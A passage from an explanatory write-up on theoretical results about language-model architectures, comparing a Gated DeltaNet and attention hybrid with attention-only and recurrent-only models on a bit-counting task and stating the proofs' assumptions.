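A hybrid with one Gated DeltaNet layer and two attention layers can solve this without any written steps. The recurrent layer tracks whether the count is odd, and the attention layers find the requested bit. In this construction, each bit appears twice in the input, which lets the recurrent layer work without negative eigenvalues. The hybrid's width only has to grow with the logarithm of the text's length.

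An attention-only model with fixed depth and similarly slow growth in width must write a number of steps that grows as a power of the text's length. A model with only Gated DeltaNet layers needs a state of at least $n - 1$ bits, however many steps it writes. By the earlier counting argument, two strings can share a state only if they have the same correct answer at every position. Two different strings can meet this condition only if one is the other with every bit flipped. At most two of the $2^n$ strings can therefore share a state, so the model needs at least $2^{n-1}$ states, which require $n - 1$ bits.

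These results don't depend on an unproven conjecture, unlike the limit on transformers in Olmo Hybrid's theorems. They assume that the model stores its numbers with a fixed precision, whereas Merrill and colleagues let precision grow slowly with the length of the text. Steifer constructs the hybrid's weights by hand, so the proof doesn't show whether ordinary training would produce them.
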